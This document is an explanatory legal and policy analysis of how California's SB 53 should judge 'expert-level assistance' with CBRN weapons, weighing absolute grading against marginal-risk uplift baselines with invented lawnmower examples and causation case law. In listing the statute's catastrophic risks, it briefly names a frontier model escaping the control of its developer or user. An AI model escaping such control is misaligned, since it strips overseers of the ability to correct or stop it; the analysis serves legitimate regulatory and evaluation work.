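# Counterfactual baselines for judging AI weapons assistance under California's SB 53

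## What SB 53 says about expert-level weapons assistance

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first US legislation on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

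SB 53 requires developers of the AI models it covers to disclose how they handle "catastrophic risk". The statutory definition of that term includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A separate public-information exclusion leaves out risk from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere. The Legislature did not explain what makes assistance expert-level, or settle whether a company should judge the quality of a model's help or how much that help adds to what textbooks, search engines and other tools provide.

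SB 53 does not ban any model or require a licence to release one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. It noted that developers must disclose whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, but that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The largest developers must, however, follow what they publish. If one promises to withhold a model under certain conditions and breaks that promise, it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

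### Who the law covers

The act distinguishes between foundation models and frontier models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It has no minimum size, so a model small enough to run on a laptop can be one. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

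A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI was a large one.

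Outsiders cannot easily check such a list, because companies often don't disclose their training compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gave the example of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. If Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, fine-tunes it, and if Alibaba's undisclosed compute counts toward the total, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. In discussing SB 53's unclear terms, Curl covers only this compute threshold and does not mention "expert-level".

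### Uplift, baselines and control groups

People who argue about weapons assistance use terms from experiments, which a simple example can introduce. Suppose a researcher gives sixty people who have never repaired an engine a lawnmower each, all with the same fault. Twenty get the manufacturer's printed manual, twenty get only a search engine, and twenty get a search engine and a chatbot. In this invented example, 5 people with the manual have a working mower by the end of the afternoon, compared with 10 with only the search engine and 13 with the search engine and chatbot.

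The people without the chatbot are the control group, and their results represent the counterfactual baseline, which is what a person could find or do without the model. Uplift is the increase in performance, or in the chance of success, that comes from access to the model. The chatbot's uplift is 3 people in 20, or 15 percentage points, compared with the search engine, and 8 in 20, or 40 points, compared with the manual. If the researcher had set the threshold for material uplift at 20 points beforehand, the chatbot would meet that threshold compared with the manual but not compared with the search engine, even though its answers were the same.

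Marginal risk is the same subtraction applied to danger: the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

Some ways of judging the chatbot don't need a control group. A master mechanic could grade its answers as professional or amateurish without considering what other help the novices had. A librarian could check whether the manual already contains the same instructions. The librarian's check is also a comparison, but it compares documents, so nobody has to attempt a repair. Its result can differ from the experiment's. The manual may contain every step the chatbot gave, yet more novices may succeed with the chatbot because it told them which page applied to their mower.

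### The definition, clause by clause

Section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code defines catastrophic risk. Paragraph (1) sets out what counts, and paragraph (2) contains the exclusions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the section.

For a risk to be "foreseeable and material," a developer must be able to anticipate it, and it must be large enough to matter. Neither adjective comes with a point of reference, so "material" could mean large in absolute terms or large compared with the risks people already live with.

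Paragraph (2) repeats the phrase "a foreseeable and material risk" when it excludes risks from publicly accessible information from the definition of catastrophic risk. A risk from public information can therefore apparently be material. If "material" already meant "over and above what is public", the exclusion would have nothing to exclude. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the comparison with public sources comes from the exclusion and not from the phrase itself. Legislatures sometimes repeat themselves to be safe, and this one did so a few lines later.

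Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model the public has never used can therefore pose such a risk.

The developer's activity must be something that will "materially contribute" to the harm. Contributing is less than causing, and help can contribute to a harm even if identical help was available elsewhere. Whether the contribution is material is harder to say. This could depend on how large a part the help played, which requires no comparison, or on whether the harm would have happened without it, which is a counterfactual question. The words allow either approach. Any comparison would be between outcomes, because the phrase links the developer's conduct to deaths and damage and does not describe the help itself.

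To meet SB 53's harm thresholds, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share value does not count. The thresholds apply to total harm, and the statute contains no instruction to subtract the harm an attacker would have done anyway, so they do not indicate a baseline.

The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things. One is providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, and help with either creation or release is enough. The other two are carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

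"Expert-level" most naturally describes help of the kind that an expert would give, which is what the master mechanic judges. The clause does not mention the person who receives the help or the other resources that person has. A reader could take it to mean help that lifts the recipient to an expert's level, in which case the recipient's starting point would matter, but that stretches the usual meaning of "level". It is also unclear which expert sets the standard, since a general mechanic and a specialist in small two-stroke engines would give different advice.

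The public-information exclusion in paragraph (2)(A) makes the comparison explicit. It excludes risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a ..." from a source other than a foundation model. The word "otherwise" means that applying the exclusion involves looking at what is available outside the model, and "similar" means comparing that information with the model's output.

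The exclusion's comparison covers only "information", whereas paragraph (1) refers to "assistance". Much of what a helper does, such as spotting a mistake or deciding what to try next, does not fit comfortably under "information". The comparison also depends on whether the information is accessible, with no mention of whether a given person would have found or understood it. In the lawnmower example, this is the librarian's check, not the experiment. Deriving a requirement of measured uplift from the exclusion takes further argument, which the text neither supplies nor rules out.

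This clause uses both terms for models. The information must come from a frontier model, but the public source must be something other than a *foundation* model, which is a much wider category. Under a literal reading, a developer cannot rely on a smaller chatbot already giving the same answer.

Of the remaining exclusions, paragraph (2)(B) covers lawful activity of the federal government and has no bearing on baselines. Paragraph (2)(C) excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Applying this clause means separating the model's share of the harm from the other software's share, which is a kind of comparison. But the clause applies only to other software, not to a printed manual or a knowledgeable friend. It also adds little, since paragraph (1) already requires a material contribution. This repetition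 weakens the structural argument about "material risk" above.

### The terms without a definition

Section 22757.11 defines twelve terms, but it does not define "expert-level", "publicly accessible", "substantially similar form" or "materially contribute".

The mower example shows the gaps. It is unclear whether a workshop manual that the manufacturer sells only to authorised dealers is publicly accessible, or whether a general chapter on carburettors is similar in form to a conversation that diagnoses one particular machine. The Assembly committee's analysis is also inconsistent. Its opening summary applies the exclusion to information in "substantially the same form" as a public source, while its list of definitions on the next page uses the bill's own phrase, "substantially similar form". The summary's wording would exclude less, because two things can be similar without being the same.

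### Duties that depend on the definition

What counts as a catastrophic risk determines how far several of the act's duties reach.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where the definition comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The framework describes the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its mitigations |
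| Summarise risk assessments in a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company |
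| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | All frontier developers | One of the four kinds of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The definition fixes what such a statement is about; reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |
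| Refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |

A developer that reads the definition narrowly can therefore say less about a model's weapons-related abilities than one that reads it broadly, and both can believe they are complying. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties.

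The whistleblower rules repeat the definition in section 1107 of the Labor Code but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout, so an employee's report can concern one of a frontier developer's smaller models. This version also contains the public-information exclusion, with the same undefined words.

### Whether the wording has changed since 2025

The definition appears to stand as the Legislature enacted it. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. One sets up a scheme for independent organisations that assess AI risks, and its final text, on the bill tracker GovBuddy's page *SB 813* (2026), adds sections only to the Government Code. The other, listed as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns the registration of AI auditors. Its March 2026 draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also added a chapter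 to the Government Code. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) covers the 22 major privacy and AI bills that Newsom signed in the session and describes none of them as amending SB 53. It does not cover every minor bill, so a small technical change remains possible.

The act's annual review does not cover the weapons clause. Each year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists them as "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Curl wrote that the department can update the definition of "frontier model", but the statute allows it only to make recommendations to the Legislature. The act gives no agency express authority to define "expert-level"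 by regulation, so developers have to choose a meaning first, and the Attorney General and the courts may later disagree with it.

### The question the text leaves open

A model might give help that a specialist would grade as expert, even though a patient novice could get nearly as far using a library and a search engine. On the absolute reading of SB 53, this help counts because of its quality, whatever else is available, and the exclusion removes only information that a public source already offers in similar form. On the relative reading, help counts according to how much it adds to the counterfactual baseline, and here it adds little. The combined reading requires help to be expert-level and to add something to public sources. It differs from the relative reading when a model makes a complete beginner merely competent, because that help adds a great deal without being expert-level.

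The act calls for liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes", which favours broad disclosure, but the exclusion is also part of the act. When deciding whether its model gives expert-level assistance, must a developer also consider what the same person could have done without the model?

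## The case for judging assistance in absolute terms

Under the absolute reading, a developer assesses how good its model's help is and considers other sources only when applying the public-information exclusion.

Under the phrase "expert-level assistance," the standard is a human expert, not a search engine or library. The Legislature put the comparison with other sources in the exclusion instead, and courts often treat such differences between provisions as deliberate.

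The duty to publish a safety framework gives a little further support. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework's thresholds concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A model's capabilities stay the same when someone builds a better search engine. But whether those capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk" still depends on the disputed definition.

The human expert in SB 53 works more like the pass mark in an exam than a baseline for marginal risk, although *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance among such baselines. Nobody subtracts the expert's performance from the model's or asks whether the user could have hired an expert instead.

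### The redundancy argument

Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. If "assistance" already meant help beyond what a person could get elsewhere, a chatbot that repeated a page of a freely available manual would give no assistance, and there would be no risk for the exclusion of publicly available information to remove. The exclusion also has little effect on the other two kinds of incident, unsupervised crimes and escape from control, because those depend much more on what a model does than on the information it outputs.

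The exclusion's last words strengthen the argument because they rule out a foundation model as the public source. If "assistance" were judged against everything a person could use, the comparison would include other chatbots, and developers could rely on sources that the exclusion does not allow.

A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the clause among "various exemptions" that amendments added. An exemption normally excludes something the rule would otherwise cover, although legislators sometimes add one just to reassure people.

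The exclusion would still change some outcomes on the relative reading. Imagine that the lawnmower manual is online but so deep in the search results that hardly any novice finds it. A chatbot that supplies the text would help novices a great deal, which would count on the relative reading, but the exclusion would rule it out because the text is public. The exclusion could also be a shortcut, since checking a document is much easier than running an experiment. And SB 53 has another redundancy, in the clause about other software. The redundancy argument makes the absolute reading more likely, but a court could reject it without misreading the text.

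### Three meanings of "expert-level"

A reader who accepts all this still has to decide what counts as "expert-level" assistance. The term has at least three possible meanings, each involving a different kind of expert.

"Expert-level assistance" could mean output that an expert would approve. To test a model's repair advice by this standard, for example, a developer could mix its answers to a fixed set of questions with answers from working mechanics, then ask other mechanics to grade them all without knowing who wrote which. The model would pass if its answers scored about as well as the mechanics' answers, even if a novice couldn't follow them.

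"Expert-level assistance" could also mean the kind of help an expert tutor gives. A good tutor finds out what the learner has tried, notices problems such as a loose wire, and chooses the next step accordingly. A single answer can't show this, so the test needs whole conversations. The developer could script a simulated novice who makes known mistakes, count how many the model catches, and have experienced instructors grade the rest of its help. This test still needs no control group, because it doesn't measure how the learner would have done alone.

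Or it could mean help that is useful to an expert. An engineer at the mower factory might ask the model about a vibration she cannot explain, then report whether the answer helped. Her judgment already involves a comparison, because she will find little use in an answer she already knew or could easily have worked out. This meaning therefore fits the absolute reading badly, and it also fits the text badly because the clause does not restrict who receives the help.

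The same chatbot can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| What the chatbot does | Would an expert approve the output? | Is it expert tutoring? | Is it useful to an expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the right chapter of the manual | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Coaches a novice until he finds the loose wire | Probably | Yes | No |
| Gives the factory engineer a terse, correct explanation of the vibration | Yes | No | Yes |

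The word "assistance" favours tutoring, since it suggests helping someone through a task. But if only tutoring counted, recited public information would hardly ever be expert-level, so the exclusion would remove almost nothing on the absolute reading too. The redundancy argument therefore works only if approved output also counts. The most defensible version of the absolute reading probably accepts either tutoring or approved output, which is broad, but nothing in the clause forbids it.

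### The practical appeal of a fixed grade

A developer can grade a model's answers before releasing it, which matters because SB 53 covers risks from development and internal use, when there may be no outside users to study. A human trial needs volunteers, a control group and time, and a trial about weapons has to stop well short of the real task. An answer's grade also stays the same when other tools improve. Two developers that use the same questions and graders can compare their results, which fits the Legislature's finding that reporting should be standardized and objective.

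Other dangerous industries use fixed criteria. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, want foundation models to meet established risk thresholds too. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing traditional safety methods with ill-defined alternatives that speed up military adoption.

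The analogy is imperfect because those figures are probabilities of harm, while an expert's grade measures only what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues themselves warn that capability thresholds often leave out outside factors such as who the attackers are. Williams and colleagues add that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk, since catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin. Neither point contradicts the claim that grading is easy, because grading determines only whether the help is expert-level. The developer must still judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

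The grade can also change over time. If mechanics start to work with AI tools, they may expect more from a professional answer, and an answer that passed in 2025 could look ordinary a few years later. A developer could limit this drift by keeping the original marking guide and a set of graded answers.

Another argument concerns the consequences of mistakes. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a developer that wrongly counts some help as expert-level may publish an assessment it could have left out, while wrongly discounting the help may leave the state and the public uninformed about a serious danger. The argument weakens if the developer's own framework makes it withhold a model after such a finding, because a mistaken finding then does much more harm than an unnecessary disclosure would.

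### Critics of marginal risk

Some writers reject marginal risk as an excuse for dangerous AI. The bluntest example is the essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI. It describes a hypothetical laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that finding a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The essay also argues that judging AI by marginal risk discourages developers from cooperating, and that developers can get around the test by increasing risk in small steps. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

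A reader's reply to the essay contains a calculation that arguably helps the essay's case, because it shows that a developer can add little risk even when the absolute risk is huge. The reader imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI and, if they do, a 10% chance of making it safe enough. The chance that at least one builds it is 99.2%, and the first to do so has a 90% chance of causing disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is 89.28%. With only two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The reader was correcting the essay's rough estimate of how much risk each developer adds, and the essay's author accepted the correction.

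It is less clear that any of this applies to textbooks. Two careless laboratories are separate hazards that together create roughly a 2% chance of a pandemic each month. A chatbot and a library book with the same instructions are closer to substitutes, because someone who has read the book gains little from getting the same instructions again. The chatbot adds danger mainly if it reaches people who would never have opened the book or could not have followed it. That may well happen, but we would have to compare the chatbot with the book to find out.

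Critics mostly object to comparisons with other AI systems. Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but they find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope in which developers accept progressively more dangerous models, but it considers comparisons with internet searches useful. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns that baselines that include existing AI models can make each new model look safe while the total risk grows.

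Some older industries also use relative criteria. Ziosi and colleagues note that one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The critics give good reasons for SB 53's refusal to count other foundation models as public sources, but weaker reasons for ignoring textbooks and search engines.

### A federal crime with no exception for public information

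Federal criminal law shows that a legislature can regulate weapons instruction without considering what else the learner could have read. Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so. The person must intend the instruction to be used for a federal crime of violence, or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. The subsection has no exception for information that is already public. It also sets no standard of quality, so amateurish instructions can qualify.

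The missing exception is more significant because Congress had been told that bomb-making instructions were easy to find. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a recipe for a similar bomb was on the internet within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate approved a ban that June, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a Justice Department study and also removed the proposal from later defence bills. In April 1997, the department reported that would-be bomb-makers "can easily obtain detailed instructions from readily accessible sources", including reference books and the internet. It still supported a new law because it expected such instructions to help future attackers and thought existing laws left gaps. Congress enacted section 842(p) in 1999, with a maximum prison sentence of 20 years.

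Congress therefore knew that the instruction was publicly available and did not think this made it harmless. Section 842(p) instead spares chemistry teachers and librarians by requiring intent or knowledge that they lack. The First Amendment made some such limit necessary. The Justice Department warned that the government generally cannot punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous.

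SB 53's weapons clause has no intent requirement. California instead narrowed its definition by excluding public information. The federal crime shows that a rule can work without a counterfactual comparison, but it is poor evidence of what California meant. A lawyer arguing for the relative reading could point out that Congress included no such exclusion.

### The chatbot that recites a textbook

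The obvious objection to the absolute reading is that it covers too much. If a chatbot accurately recites a public textbook, an expert would approve the output, but it would be strange to call this a catastrophic risk when the same book is in the library.

Defenders of the absolute reading can reply that the exclusion exists for this case. It covers word-for-word recitation, and the phrase "substantially similar form" should cover close paraphrase. The reply is weaker if the book is hard to obtain, like the dealers' workshop manual. It succeeds in the ordinary case, so the absolute reading does not require a developer to treat a model that recites a library book as more dangerous than the library.

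A harder case is a chatbot that helps someone repair a mower using only facts from the textbook, but also asks what the user can see, spots a mistake and explains which step to repeat. The exclusion covers the facts but perhaps not the coaching. On the absolute reading, this help counts if a good instructor would have done the same, even if a neighbour who repairs mowers would have helped the user anyway.

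Supporters of the absolute reading can answer that weapons are different because few specialists would patiently coach a stranger through building one. That is probably true, but this defense relies on how scarce such help is without the model, which is a counterfactual comparison. To keep the reading purely absolute, supporters would have to say that the chatbot's coaching counts even if every town had an equally good instructor willing to teach anyone who asked.

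## The case for judging assistance against what people could do without the model

On the relative reading, a chatbot that coaches someone through a mower repair adds little in a town full of willing instructors, however good its coaching, but may add a great deal in a town with none.

Supporters of this reading can argue that SB 53 defines a risk, and that withholding a model would save nobody if an attacker would have done the same harm at the same time without it. A developer that ignores this would also have to give the same warning about a model that only explains what people can find in any library and a model that lets a beginner do what used to take years of training. The state would learn more from a disclosure that distinguished between them.

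### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of marginal risk in AI. It covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The paper adapts a method from computer security into six steps for assessing how much misuse these models add beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. One of its examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

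1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, how it would happen, and who would attempt it with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from lone hackers to groups that governments sponsor.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers already had free tools that search for flaws automatically.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, and some pay outsiders to report bugs.
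4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open-weight models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models to find flaws and repair them first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and would invest in using them.

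Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they were judging the models of early 2024 and expected the risk to change as models improved. When they applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people, the result was much more worrying. Open-weight models had made such images far easier for non-experts to produce, and the researchers saw no strong defence. So a model can still count as adding risk under this framework even if an older tool, in this case photo-editing software, could do something similar.

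Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study had found that open-weight models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it had not described the existing risk, and they noted that such information was already on the internet. They said an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that the models made society less safe. They also acknowledged that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

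A developer applying this framework to SB 53 would have to consider defences as well as information. The weapons clause does not mention defences, but the chance that anyone will die depends on them.

### How governments and sceptics used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the marginal-risk approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had ordered. The report drew on 332 public comments, and commenters who discussed the approach generally supported it. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open-weight models already in circulation.

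Only the comparison with search engines and other non-AI technology fits SB 53 well, because the statute also covers closed models and under its exclusion another foundation model does not count as a public source. NTIA also cautioned that its approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe systems existed. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

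Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), including Kapoor and Bommasani, used marginal risk more sceptically in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They criticised an early study in which students used chatbots to research biological attacks, because it did not compare the chatbots with the internet. The studies that did make this comparison had found no clear gain from using chatbots. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack.

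They also argued that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose, by analogy, that a novice attempting a repair has a 50% chance of finding the fault, then a 10% chance of getting the right part, and then a 10% chance of fitting it properly. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. A chatbot that raises the chance of finding the fault by 40 percentage points, to 90%, raises the overall chance by only 0.4 points, to 0.9%.

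This argument depends on the model helping at only one stage. If the chatbot also doubled the novice's chances at both later stages, the overall chance would be 3.6%, more than seven times the chance without the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators separately measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

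Peppin and colleagues reviewed evidence that is now old, and they said themselves that dismissing the potential for AI to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists later studies with results ranging from no significant gain to a fourfold improvement in novices' accuracy. The 2024 review's method is still useful, but developers can't rely on its conclusion for current models.

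### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Researchers have continued to use the same comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the advantage that a determined user gains from a model relative to open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Expressed as probabilities, this is:

Uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

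The baseline tools appear in both terms because people who get a chatbot still have their search engine. An experiment that gave one group only a chatbot and the other only a search engine would show which is better, but not how much the chatbot adds to the search engine.

Uplift can be negative, for instance if a chatbot's confident mistakes mislead people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement and doesn't specify the comparison that the researchers made.

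People often describe uplift as a ratio instead, dividing one probability by the other. The two methods can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In this invented example, people have one day to rebuild a seized mower engine:

| Person | Chance without the chatbot | Chance with the chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 times |
| Experienced hobbyist | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 1.1 times |

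The chatbot produces 20 extra successes per 1,000 novices and 40 per 1,000 hobbyists, even though the ratio makes its effect look far larger for novices. A headline saying that the chatbot "triples" a novice's chances would be accurate, though 97% of novices would still fail.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as a difference rather than a ratio, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A difference also suits SB 53 better, since the act is concerned with deaths and damage. A ratio is still worth reporting, particularly when researchers can estimate how much a model changes someone's chances but don't know the original chance.

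### The user, the time and the tools

A model's uplift depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that people acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical ability still limits them. Governments and similarly well-equipped groups may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement could be more dangerous in their hands because they have specialists and laboratories. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

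The measured uplift also depends on how much time people get. In the earlier lawnmower experiment, the chatbot's uplift over a search engine was 15 points after one afternoon. Suppose everyone had come back for a second day, and 17 of the 20 people with only the search engine had finished, compared with 18 of the 20 who also had the chatbot. The same chatbot's uplift would have fallen to 5 points. If the researcher had stopped everyone after ten minutes, perhaps nobody in either group would have finished, and the uplift would have been zero.

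Uplift also depends on the control group's tools. The same chatbot's uplift was 40 points over a control group with the printed manual. If that group could also have phoned a mechanic, the chatbot might have added nothing.

The relative reading has a serious weakness because a developer could make a model look safer by giving the control group more time or better tools, and SB 53 does not specify either. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI developers already use different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world and their own previous models.

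Supporters can reply that the first step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework partly addresses this problem by requiring the developer to identify the attackers and their resources. The developer could do this before seeing any results and publish its choices in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires of large developers. That would make a convenient baseline easier to spot, although it wouldn't make the baseline correct.

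### "Materially contribute" as a causal test

The strongest support for the relative reading is the requirement that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. This requirement raises a question of causation, which California courts usually answer by considering what would have happened otherwise.

Lawyers use two tests to decide whether conduct caused a harm. The but-for test is met if the harm would not have happened without the conduct, and the substantial-factor test is met if the conduct played more than a remote or trivial part in the harm. Chief Justice Lucas's opinion in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) rejected California's but-for jury instruction in favour of the substantial-factor one. The case concerned a 12-year-old boy who drowned in a lake. The jury had found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death.

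The change left the counterfactual in place. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if "the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". According to the instruction's notes, the substantial-factor test includes the but-for test in most cases.

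One case in those notes resembles the argument about public information. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver blamed a defect in her car for breaking her ankles in a crash, and General Motors presented evidence that the crash would have broken them even without the defect. The California Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to a jury instruction that, if so, the defect was not a cause. A developer might similarly argue that an attacker would have succeeded with library books alone.

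The exception is when two causes operate at the same time and each would have been enough alone. If two tanks burst and each holds enough water to flood the same cellar, neither owner escapes blame because the other tank would have flooded it anyway. An unopened library book does not fit this exception, because it played no part in what happened. The case would come closer if an attacker used both the book and the model but needed only one of them. The model might then count as a cause even though the outcome would have been the same without it.

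These rules come from lawsuits over past injuries, so they are only a guide to a statute about future risk. They also give developers less protection than the relative reading may seem to offer. The notes quote the California Supreme Court's view that even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is a substantial factor. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), defendants cannot avoid responsibility just because something else also contributed. A developer that borrows the counterfactual from these cases would struggle to use them to justify a high threshold for material uplift.

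The word "material" supports the relative reading less than "contribute" does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also refers to a "materially false" statement and a "material modification" of a safety framework, where the word means important enough to matter. The Legislature wrote an explicit comparison into its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes certain deception by a model that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the weapons clause has no word like "increased". However, the relative reading gets some support from the act's findings, where the Legislature praises a state working group that had advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk.

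Even if a developer accepts the causal argument that its model must make a difference to the harm, it must still decide whether the help was "expert-level." A comparison with what people could do without the model could replace the expert's grade only if "expert-level" described how much the model improves the user's abilities, which is a strained reading.

The invented engine figures show why developers shouldn't copy the courtroom test exactly. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. Suppose a novice rebuilds the engine with the chatbot, and that everyone who could have managed without the chatbot would also manage with it. One in three successful novices would have succeeded anyway, so there is a 67% chance that the chatbot made the difference. For a successful hobbyist the chance is only 4 in 44, or about 9%.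 The but-for test would therefore count the chatbot as a cause of the novice's success but not the hobbyist's, even though the chatbot produces twice as many extra successes per thousand hobbyists as per thousand novices. A court looking back at a single success needs the ratio between the success rates with and without the chatbot. But SB 53 defines a risk that a model "will" contribute to harm, and to estimate future harm a developer needs the difference between those rates.

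### Small uplift across many users

A model used by millions of people might cause a disaster even if the uplift it gives each of them is too small to measure in an experiment. Critics can fairly say that a threshold for the average user would miss this.

Suppose an engine is so badly damaged that only 1 novice in 10,000 can rebuild it without help, or 2 in 10,000 with a chatbot. The uplift is 0.01 percentage points. But if 1,000 novices try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 9.5% to about 18.1%. This increase matters under SB 53 because a single incident is enough.

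The relative reading does not require a threshold for each person, because a developer can compare the total risk with and without the model, including the number of attempts. That comparison depends on how many people would try to build or release a weapon, a number far smaller than the number of users but much harder to estimate. The developer should also count people who might try only because the model made the task seem possible. Their baseline chance of success is zero, since they would not have tried without the model. A study that tells all its volunteers to attempt the task cannot detect whether the model leads more people to try.

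### Outcomes too rare to measure

Nobody can run an experiment in which the outcome is a mass-casualty attack. Even a trial with a harmless task must be very large if few participants succeed. By a standard approximation, a trial needs roughly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% at the 5% significance level. It would need about 235,000 in each group to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

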